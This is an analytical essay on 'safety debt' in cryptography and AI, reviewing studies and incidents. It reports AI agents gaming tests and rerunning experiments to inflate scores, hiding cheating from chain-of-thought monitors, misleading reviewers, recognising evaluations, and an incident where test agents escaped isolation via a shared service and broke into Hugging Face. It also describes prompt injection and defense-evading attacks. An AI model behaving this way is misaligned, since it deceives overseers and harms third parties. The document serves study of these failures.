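Two days after the lattice papers appeared, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US agencies responsible for cybersecurity, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. Eight large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, supported the call for a faster switch.

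These discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on 5 December that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so they are latent defects in the strict sense. The companies published no details, but they brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is stronger evidence of concern than a press release.

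Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. The NSA told operators to look for several methods, including most elliptic curves, but accepted large RSA keys and the larger curve P-384 for the time being. Valsorda infers that the common 256-bit curves, such as P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Ryan Hurst, another security engineer, is less sure. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the same list would have appeared with or without a new attack. Schneier later heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, which makes Valsorda's inference more likely, although the report is secondhand.

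As with hash functions, a cryptographic system can be "broken" even if nobody can carry out the attack. The best published attack on P-256 using ordinary computers needs about 2^128 steps. If somebody cut that to 2^100, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Whitehouse said that he didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and that people shouldn't worry about their bank accounts (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

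Whitehouse also said that organizations could no longer excuse delay by arguing that quantum computers "may never turn up". His argument is strong if the new attack works on ordinary computers, because the old algorithms would then be in danger even if quantum computers never arrived. But he declined to say whether it does, so nobody without access to the secret information can check.

For planning, z has to be the time until the first practical attack of any kind. Suppose the skeptic who gave quantum computers a 1 percent chance a year adds a 2 percent chance a year that somebody finds a practical attack by mathematics alone. Over 17 years, the chance of at least one practical attack rises from 16 percent to about 40 percent. *Quantum Horizon* found that Bitcoin and Ethereum, which both use 256-bit elliptic curves, had years to spare, but it considered only attacks by quantum computers.

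Whoever first discovered the weaknesses may also have kept them secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of them, and says only people with access to classified information can answer. He also cites a Reuters report that the agency has shut down the AI companies' research on breaking cryptography and proposed rules for any research that continues. Schneier thought a similar instruction OpenAI gave its own researchers would help for a few months, until freely available models caught up. A ban could delay the attack, but it would also stop the researchers most likely to warn everyone else.

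### Moving quickly without breaking things

Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, fears that the secrecy will cause a panicked version of the year 2000 repairs, without the years of planning and testing. A rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down while engineers work on them. The NSA worries that equipment bought today without post-quantum protection may need expensive new hardware later, so delay can also cost money even if no attack comes.

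Owners can hedge by using a hybrid, which combines an old algorithm with a new one. The browser and the server agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mix the two to make the key, so an attacker has to break both algorithms. Most of the ML-KEM traffic that Cloudflare sees is already hybrid. The NSA had advised against hybrids, but its December guidance allows them, which Valsorda takes as a sign of how much it wants people to hurry.

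A hybrid needs slightly more computing and leaves engineers with two algorithms to maintain. It also protects less than it appears to if both algorithms are weak. The most common hybrid pairs ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. Within three days, researchers published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM, and the US government issued a warning that probably concerned the curve.

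CIRG therefore also recommends that engineers build systems that let them quickly replace any single algorithm, and wants NIST to standardize more alternatives based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. Hurst wants organizations to be able to change algorithms again without an outage. After the change, their systems also have to refuse the old algorithm, which most RADIUS servers did not do.

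## Alignment problems carried from one AI system to the next

A company replacing a weak cipher can choose one that cryptographers have already published and tried to break. AI developers have no comparably tested fix for several faults they have known about for years. They release a system with partial safeguards and then train a more capable one in much the same way, so the new system often has the same faults.

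### Safety debt before chatbots

The idea of safety debt comes from work on drone software. *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* (Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser, 2018) describes software for flying several small drones at once, for instance to search a river for someone in trouble. The software was supposed to control up to 50 drones and keep them at least 3 meters apart. Early versions could fly several drones together, but reliable collision avoidance took much longer to build. To continue field tests, the team added a temporary rule that flight routes must not overlap.

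The team called this unfinished work "safety debt", meaning safety requirements that developers leave unmet so they can release a working version sooner. The rule about routes was a good workaround because anybody could check it on a map. One team member, the "safety master", tracked the debt and had the final say on whether a version was safe to release.

Another of the team's debts was harder to fix. A new operator took manual control of a drone with the throttle in the wrong position, and the drone fell 30 meters and broke. The team wanted drones to hover when a person took over, but it also required the person to get control immediately. While it looked for a design that did both, it trained operators to check the switch.

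### The debt card

*Position*, the 2026 paper on AI safety debt, applies the idea to frontier AI. In loan terms, the principal is the cost of closing a system's safety gaps, and the interest is what the gaps cost in the meantime, such as the wages of people who check the system's work by hand. The developer and everyone else also bear the expected harm, called the exposure.

The paper gives four reasons why this debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt:

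1. What AI systems can do, and where people use them, changes unpredictably.
2. Closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem.
3. The harm falls largely on third parties.
4. Adversaries may exploit the gaps, and so may the AI systems themselves.

Most of this is also true of ciphers, whose deadlines are unpredictable and whose attackers are hostile. But an AI system, unlike a cipher or a two-digit year, may look for a way around its tests.

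The paper's remedy is a register of "debt cards", each of which connects a safety claim to the evidence for it and to the decisions an organization based on it. Suppose a company has a chatbot that summarizes documents, and then lets the same model send email and make payments. With invented figures, the card might change like this:

| Entry | Chatbot | Agent with email and payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
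| Safety claim | Instructions hidden in a document can't do serious harm | The same |
| Evidence | In tests, the model obeyed 1 hidden instruction in 1,000, and could only write text | The same tests, none of them with email or payments |
| Average harm per failure | $1 | $500 |
| Exposure, at 100,000 booby-trapped documents a month | $100 a month | $50,000 a month |
| Decision | Release | Require a person to approve payments until new tests are done |

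The model fails exactly as often as before, but the exposure is 500 times larger and the old tests no longer support the claim. According to *Position*, one advantage of the register is that it makes people assess in advance how their evidence will go out of date. For this card, the company would have written down at the start that any new tool invalidates the evidence.

A register is useful only if its entries are accurate, and the developer writes those entries. US agencies also reported on their own year 2000 repairs, and some of those reports were too optimistic.

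### Reward hacking since 2016

Reward hacking means scoring well on a test or training measure without doing the intended task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists avoiding it as one of five practical research problems. The paper classes it as a problem of having the wrong objective, because the measure that developers give the system isn't quite what they want. The best-known example from that time is a boat-racing game in which the AI player kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race.

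Developers use imperfect measures because good ones take more time and effort. Checking whether a program passes its tests is quick, but judging whether it is a good program takes an expert's time. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists overly simple metrics among the technical debts that AI developers take on.

The obvious response to a hack is to fix the measure that the model exploited. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but that some still get through as tasks become more complex and models more capable. Each patch repairs one measure but leaves the model's tendency to look for loopholes, so it works around the defect in the model without fixing it.

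Asking a model not to cheat doesn't help much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces a 2025 experiment by METR, an organization that tests AI models. With the original instructions, the model cheated in 80 percent of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered the rate to 70 percent. When METR asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95 percent. The round numbers suggest a small sample, so the differences may be due to chance, but the model cheated in at least 70 percent of attempts with every wording.

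Training can also pass a habit on to later models. OpenAI rewarded a model for a "nerdy" personality, and the scoring happened to favor answers that mentioned goblins. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins. Nobody was harmed, but training also rewards a model when it cheats successfully, so cheating could be passed on in the same way.

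Another patch used during training is to have a second AI system read a model's written reasoning and flag cheating. This works fairly well until developers also use the flags to penalize the model. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, models under strong pressure from such penalties kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it.

The other patch came from Anthropic. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks, known as reward hacking, also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed worked better. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to ignore them. Rogero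 notes that researchers don't really understand why this works, that it has known gaps, and that its inventors recommend it only as one defense among several. This patch is also a workaround, because it limits what the model learns from cheating but doesn't stop the cheating.

### Whether newer models cheat less

For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to review models' behavior on hacking exercises with clear rules. Every model tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1 percent. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. When the institute later asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

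AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how much it cheats, and other studies disagree with each other. Of three that Rogero compares, two found that more capable models generally cheat more, each with an exception for one company's models, and the third found that more capable models cheat less. Capable models may also behave well on standard tasks but cheat on harder ones. AISI infers that a developer's training methods matter a lot, which is mildly encouraging because developers can change them. But it says that robustly training the behavior away "may not be easy".

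The types of cheating have become more serious, even if cheating hasn't become more common. The boat found its loophole more or less by accident, but in one of the institute's exercises, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. A configuration mistake had made the exercise impossible. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

### How cheating spreads between agents

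Developers increasingly run many AI agents together, and agents can pick up cheating from each other without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The honest options were to submit correct code anyway or to report the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

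In most experiments the agents could see a record of their teammates' work, marked as accepted or rejected.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests two explanations, that an accepted cheat looks like permission and that any visible cheat shows how to get past a test that agents can't pass honestly. The second would explain why rejecting cheats helped less than one might expect.

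The cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, so most of the effect disappeared when the conversation was not passed on. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Yet on the second problem in those networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

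Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But warnings had much less effect once the cheat had been accepted in the record.

The best evidence of improvement comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It correctly identified the fault every time, so it wasn't just failing to work out how to cheat. It is still too early to call the problem fixed in that model, because Vaid used only programming problems with one faulty test, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival.

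### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some of those 198 were probably impossible.

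OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but the agents all used the same internal service for installing software. In May, during training, agents started leaving notes for each other on that service and found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service.

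The security team then blocked the routes it knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange notes and a new way out. OpenAI had blocked specific routes but hadn't changed the models' tendency to look for them. The leaders handling the response also didn't know that the message board existed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

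METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents on the message board sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The agents broke into another company's servers mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a shortcut to the flags, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they got the flags. OpenAI's version didn't check this.

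Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them joined.

OpenAI thinks its training contributed to the behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded the copying. Cheating of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. This explanation comes from OpenAI alone, because METR didn't investigate how the behavior arose.

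METR's findings also have limits. Its three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material before publication, but METR says no undisclosed redactions affected its conclusions.

OpenAI already had safeguards that would have helped. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than 100-fold. Its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if they had been running. The company had left these measures out of internal tests, partly to measure the most the models could do. These measures are all workarounds, because a model that needs the right instructions to behave still has the defect.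 If a hundredfold reduction had cut the number of attackers from 700 to 7, those 7 would still have tried, although with far less help.

OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards agents for recognizing a broken task and then asking for help or stopping. This is closer to a repair because it acts on the tendency itself. It will have succeeded if agents also stop when they meet a type of impossible task that wasn't in their training.

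### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an AI system wrongly obeys an instruction in material it reads. For example, a web page might contain a hidden line telling an AI assistant to forward its user's email. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data.

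Engineers can fix SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model, however, receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page it reads as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to follow the labels, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

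Developers have therefore tried patches such as filters for suspicious text, warnings in the instructions, and training that teaches models to rank instructions by where they came from. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr and colleagues in October 2025, tested 12 published defenses. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its own rules. The original papers for most of these defenses reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

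Attackers usually get fewer tries against a commercial product and know less about its defense, so real success rates are probably lower. But the study is a good reason to distrust any defense that has been tested only against old attacks. MD5 similarly had a good record in RADIUS mainly because few cryptographers had examined its use there. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

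The July break-in involved a similar fault without any outside attacker. One agent considered running code on Hugging Face's systems, wrote that it should not, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and ran the code, although the second had no authority to approve it. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with, and is training models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

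A developer can also limit the harm a model can do when it is fooled. An assistant that reads email from strangers but needs its user's approval to send anything can't forward the inbox on its own. Like the drone team's rule about routes, this is a workaround that people can check without understanding the model. It makes the assistant less useful, and it fails if users get into the habit of approving everything.

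### Models that recognize tests

Developers rely on tests to find out whether any of these patches work. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is how often a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing would score 50 percent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83 percent, and the human comparison group scored 92 percent. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

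These models were answering a direct question, so their answers don't show that they think about it unprompted. By March 2026 there was evidence that some models do. Rogero reports that Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6's runs on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and found that in some of them the model worked out which test it was taking and then looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

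A model's mistaken beliefs about a test can affect what it does. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were in ExploitGym, but some of them kept working for days after they had the flag because they were mistaken about its scorer.

There is less evidence so far that models hide what they can do, which would be more worrying. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models could deliberately underperform when prompted to, but that as of January the institute had not seen them try it spontaneously. The lack of observed cases is weaker evidence than usual, because a model that did this well would be hard to catch.

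Developers can make tests more realistic, which postpones the problem until models get better at telling tests from real use. They can also study real use, where there is no test to recognize. Rogero describes a 2026 study in which the research organization Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found severe cases in nearly 2 percent of the transcripts. Studying real use avoids the defect completely for the behavior it covers, but it finds harm only after it has happened, which is too late for something as serious as an attack on a hospital's network.

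Test recognition is therefore a debt that makes the other debt cards less reliable. If a card reports that a model obeyed 1 hidden instruction in 1,000, readers also have to consider whether the model detected that it was being tested.

### Whether "debt" is the right word

Calling prompt injection a debt can make a gamble sound like a decision to borrow, especially if the plan is for later AI systems to find the repair. A borrower normally knows how much he owes and how to pay it back. Cunningham's programmers knew how to rewrite their messy code, and internet providers have had IPv6 since 1998. But nobody knows how much work it would take to repair prompt injection, or whether a repair exists. *Position* partly concedes this, saying that closing a gap may mean solving an open scientific problem.

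The objection is right about the principal, but the register is still useful. Organizations that took Mosca's early advice to find their vulnerable systems had a list ready when the post-quantum standards arrived. A developer that knows which of its products let a model both read strangers' text and spend money would likewise have a list ready if a fix arrives.

A developer can also close the gap by giving the system less to do. The drone team, for example, could have flown one drone at a time indefinitely. This option limits the principal, because closing a gap never has to cost more than giving up the feature that created it. That limit may be very high for a company whose competitors keep the feature. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. In August it reported significant costs and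 delays to its research.

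## Leaving alignment to later AI systems

A leading proposal for alignment problems with no known fix is to have AI systems do more and more of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. A developer builds AI agents that can run alignment experiments and confirms that they aren't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). People and agents then work out how to align a slightly more capable generation and estimate how likely it is to scheme. If the estimate is low enough, that generation joins the work on the next one. People hand over more of the research at each step, until the agents do most of it.

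OpenAI has supported part of this idea. Its September 2026 website post *Research acceleration* argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. It adds that this is not a reason to let AI systems improve themselves as fast as possible.

### The case for waiting

The first argument for waiting is that better tools make repairs cheaper, as they did for date fields between 1996 and 1999. AI agents are already much cheaper than human researchers in alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced researchers $150 an hour for ideas, while an AI agent working on the same problems cost about $4 an hour in model fees.

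Work done now may also be unsuited to future systems. Organizations that switched to elliptic curves in 2005 had to plan another switch ten years later, and AI changes much faster than cryptography. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have to keep adapting safety tests because the old ones are too easy for more capable models. Some faults can't be studied early because they are too rare or too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a test.

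Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and the plan replaces that problem with a series of smaller ones, which is probably the best reason to take it seriously. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the current agents only have to be good enough to align the next one.

### When waiting pays

Waiting pays if the saving on the repair is larger than the exposure in the meantime:

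C₀ − C₁ > D × (1 − (1 − p)^T)

C₀ is the cost of repairing the defect now, and C₁ is the cost of repairing it after T years. D is the damage if the defect causes a disaster, and p is the chance of that disaster in any one year.

As an invented example, suppose a repair costs $500 million today but would cost $100 million in three years, because AI would do most of the work. Waiting would then save $400 million. Suppose also that a disaster would cause $10 billion of damage and could happen only once.

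| Chance of disaster per year | Exposure over three years | Result of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | $149 million | Gains $251 million |
| 1% | $297 million | Gains $103 million |
| 2% | $588 million | Loses $188 million |
| 5% | $1,426 million | Loses $1,026 million |

The decision whether to wait changes when the risk of disaster crosses about 1.35 percent a year. Nobody can estimate the risk of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent, so people who agree on everything else can reasonably disagree about waiting.

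The AI helpers might also not be available in time. If there is a 30 percent chance that the repair still costs $500 million in three years, the expected saving drops from $400 million to $280 million. Waiting would then lose money even at a risk of 1 percent a year, without counting any exposure after the third year.

Whether the developer gains by waiting depends heavily on who suffers the damage. If the developer would pay for only a tenth of it, waiting is profitable for the developer until the risk reaches almost 16 percent a year. At a risk of 2 percent a year, the developer gains about $341 million by waiting, while everyone together loses $188 million.

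For a fault with no known repair, C₀ is the cost of giving up the system or the risky feature. This cost may be far more than $500 million, which makes waiting look better to the company.

The formula measures all damage in money, so a large enough saving can outweigh any disaster. That is acceptable for a billing error, but savings can't bring back people who died while a company waited, and some of the disasters alignment researchers worry about would leave no survivors to compensate.

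*Position*, the paper on AI safety debt, argues that developers should track and manage the debt instead of continually deferring it. One reason it gives is that developers in a hurry often choose safeguards that don't scale to more advanced and less transparent models. This also weakens the argument that developers should wait because today's repairs may not fit future systems. A developer who waits has to rely on those safeguards while its models become more capable, and if repairs are likely to go out of date, the safeguards probably are too.

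### Helpers that nobody has aligned yet

The plan appears circular, because it uses AI systems to make AI systems trustworthy. If the first systems are scheming, they could sabotage the research on their successors. Supporters can answer that the first systems only have to be honest enough, and limited enough, for people to check their work, even if they aren't perfectly aligned.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the agents aren't scheming, because nobody may be able to check their answers. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

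Alignment research contains many of these. A developer can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a catastrophe just to see whether it would. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and have to decide how much they can infer about the real system from the results. They also have to combine many such results into one estimate.

Combining them is harder than it looks. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

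0.2^10 ≈ 1 in 10 million

But suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and would all be wrong if it were false. If the theory has a 5 percent chance of being false, there is at least a 5 percent chance that all ten are wrong. Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to share an assumption like this.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether, and they eventually gave up the idea after experiments contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't depend on being corrected this way, because the experiment that exposes the error may be the release of a dangerous system.

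They give several reasons why an AI researcher's errors may be harder to catch than a person's. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as putting a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name. The volume of research could overwhelm reviewers, and some of the later arguments might be too difficult for any person to follow.

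Researchers have two main ideas for dealing with this. One is to train agents on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to designing better tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agents learn to predict the wrong thing. The other idea, called scalable oversight, is to break a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue until their disagreement comes down to a single point. Some of those points will still be hard to judge, and existing methods don't handle shared errors well.

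This argument is about what could happen, and much of it also applies to repairs that people design today. If human judgment about alignment is systematically wrong, an early repair could also give false confidence. The argument is a good reason to limit how capable a system becomes before anyone can check it, but a weaker reason to prefer human researchers to AI ones.

### AI agents against ten known faults

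AI has advanced furthest on work that a computer can check, such as formal mathematics. A computer can also check some alignment research. Chen and colleagues tested AI agents on ten faults that already had public tests, including deception, reward hacking and prompt injection.

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model. The agents could build on each other's results.

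The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behavior a method closed. If a model answered honestly in 60 percent of cases before training and 70 percent afterwards, the method had closed a quarter of the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and a method scored zero unless it improved on all of them. The evaluators also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

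For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. However, the improvement didn't generalize when agents worked against only one test, so a developer can't expect a real fix from giving them a single score to improve.

The agents reduced the faults but didn't eliminate them. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, the complete system closed between 23 and 29 percent of the gap, depending on the comparison. The prompt injection result also calls for caution, because the agents trained against prepared tests rather than adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues.

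Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to suggest ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit an idea without testing and revising it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

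Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $960 excludes the cost of the computers that trained the models. The agents' advantage is that they can try a great many ideas at this price, as long as a program can score each one.

Another experiment came closer to the plan of having one AI system align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. After training with the best one, which used only about 2,400 examples, the early Opus scored 65 percent on an automated audit covering the ten faults. The released version, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

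This is the best evidence so far for deferral, because it shows that a model can cheaply do a large part of a known kind of alignment training on a stronger one. Sonnet's result is probably somewhat inflated, since it had spent those 60 hours trying to raise its score on the same audit. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole. They also didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, during which models can learn to cheat.

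The agents in the main experiment also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases the agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, and only one reached the top three for its fault.

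The monitor and reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they may have had the same blind spots. The agents' methods were also similar, with 98 percent using the same basic approach on sycophancy and 95 percent on power seeking. Their scores still improved, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of similarity when people count many studies as separate evidence.

### Research without a score to improve

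Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers. For each question, they gave an agent six days, computers for experiments and $3,000 to spend on model use, then asked the paper's own authors to grade the result as if it were a conference submission.

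The agents did all the engineering without help. The authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

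The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the problems that the human authors later raised. In dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper, without changing the research. So the poor quality was easy to see, which is better than the hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear. But the human graders had spent months on the same question, and nobody will be that well prepared to grade a solution to a problem that people have never solved.

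Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different company's model and software and saw nearly all the same failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports similar weaknesses in a test where a computer could score the result but the agents had to invent the method. Owen and Bye asked two models to devise a new training technique and compared the gains with those from a recent human technique that the models had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours on the specialized processors used to train AI. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

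Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, as some of Chen's agents had done. Their private reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would need to check everything carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

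Two newer models probably knew the human technique from their training data but still didn't match it. This suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

These limits may not last long. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI, the group that ran this test, tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the two best models met 65 percent of Epoch's requirements on a larger set of its regular work. The tasks differed, so the two results don't give a rate of progress, but the later one is much better. A plan to wait a year or two for more capable AI systems is therefore plausible.

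It is less clear that later AI systems will get better at alignment research. Researchers can measure most capabilities quickly, so agents can train a model, test it and try again. Harder alignment problems may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and some have no reliable test. Chen and colleagues say that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, even if agents work on both. In that case, waiting for better AI systems to do the alignment work would widen the gap between the two.

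### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI will probably replace the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines replacement as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

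Their biggest reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, so a year's worth of progress now takes about seven months.

The forecast changed very quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's expectations had hardly moved. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November. Earlier, the group had overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their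 published scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The group could easily be wrong about 2027, since it has recently been wrong in both directions and now depends heavily on one rough estimate for one company.

If the forecast is right, deferral is both more attractive and more dangerous. AI systems capable of helping would arrive sooner, so T in the calculation would be small, but developers would have only months to learn how to check the systems' work. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people "in an extremely bad position". They want companies to pause or slow down first.

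### OpenAI's targets

Deferral also depends on companies later doing the work they postponed. In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, which planned to have AI do much of the research on aligning more powerful AI. The company disbanded that team in 2024 and another, Mission Alignment, in February 2026.

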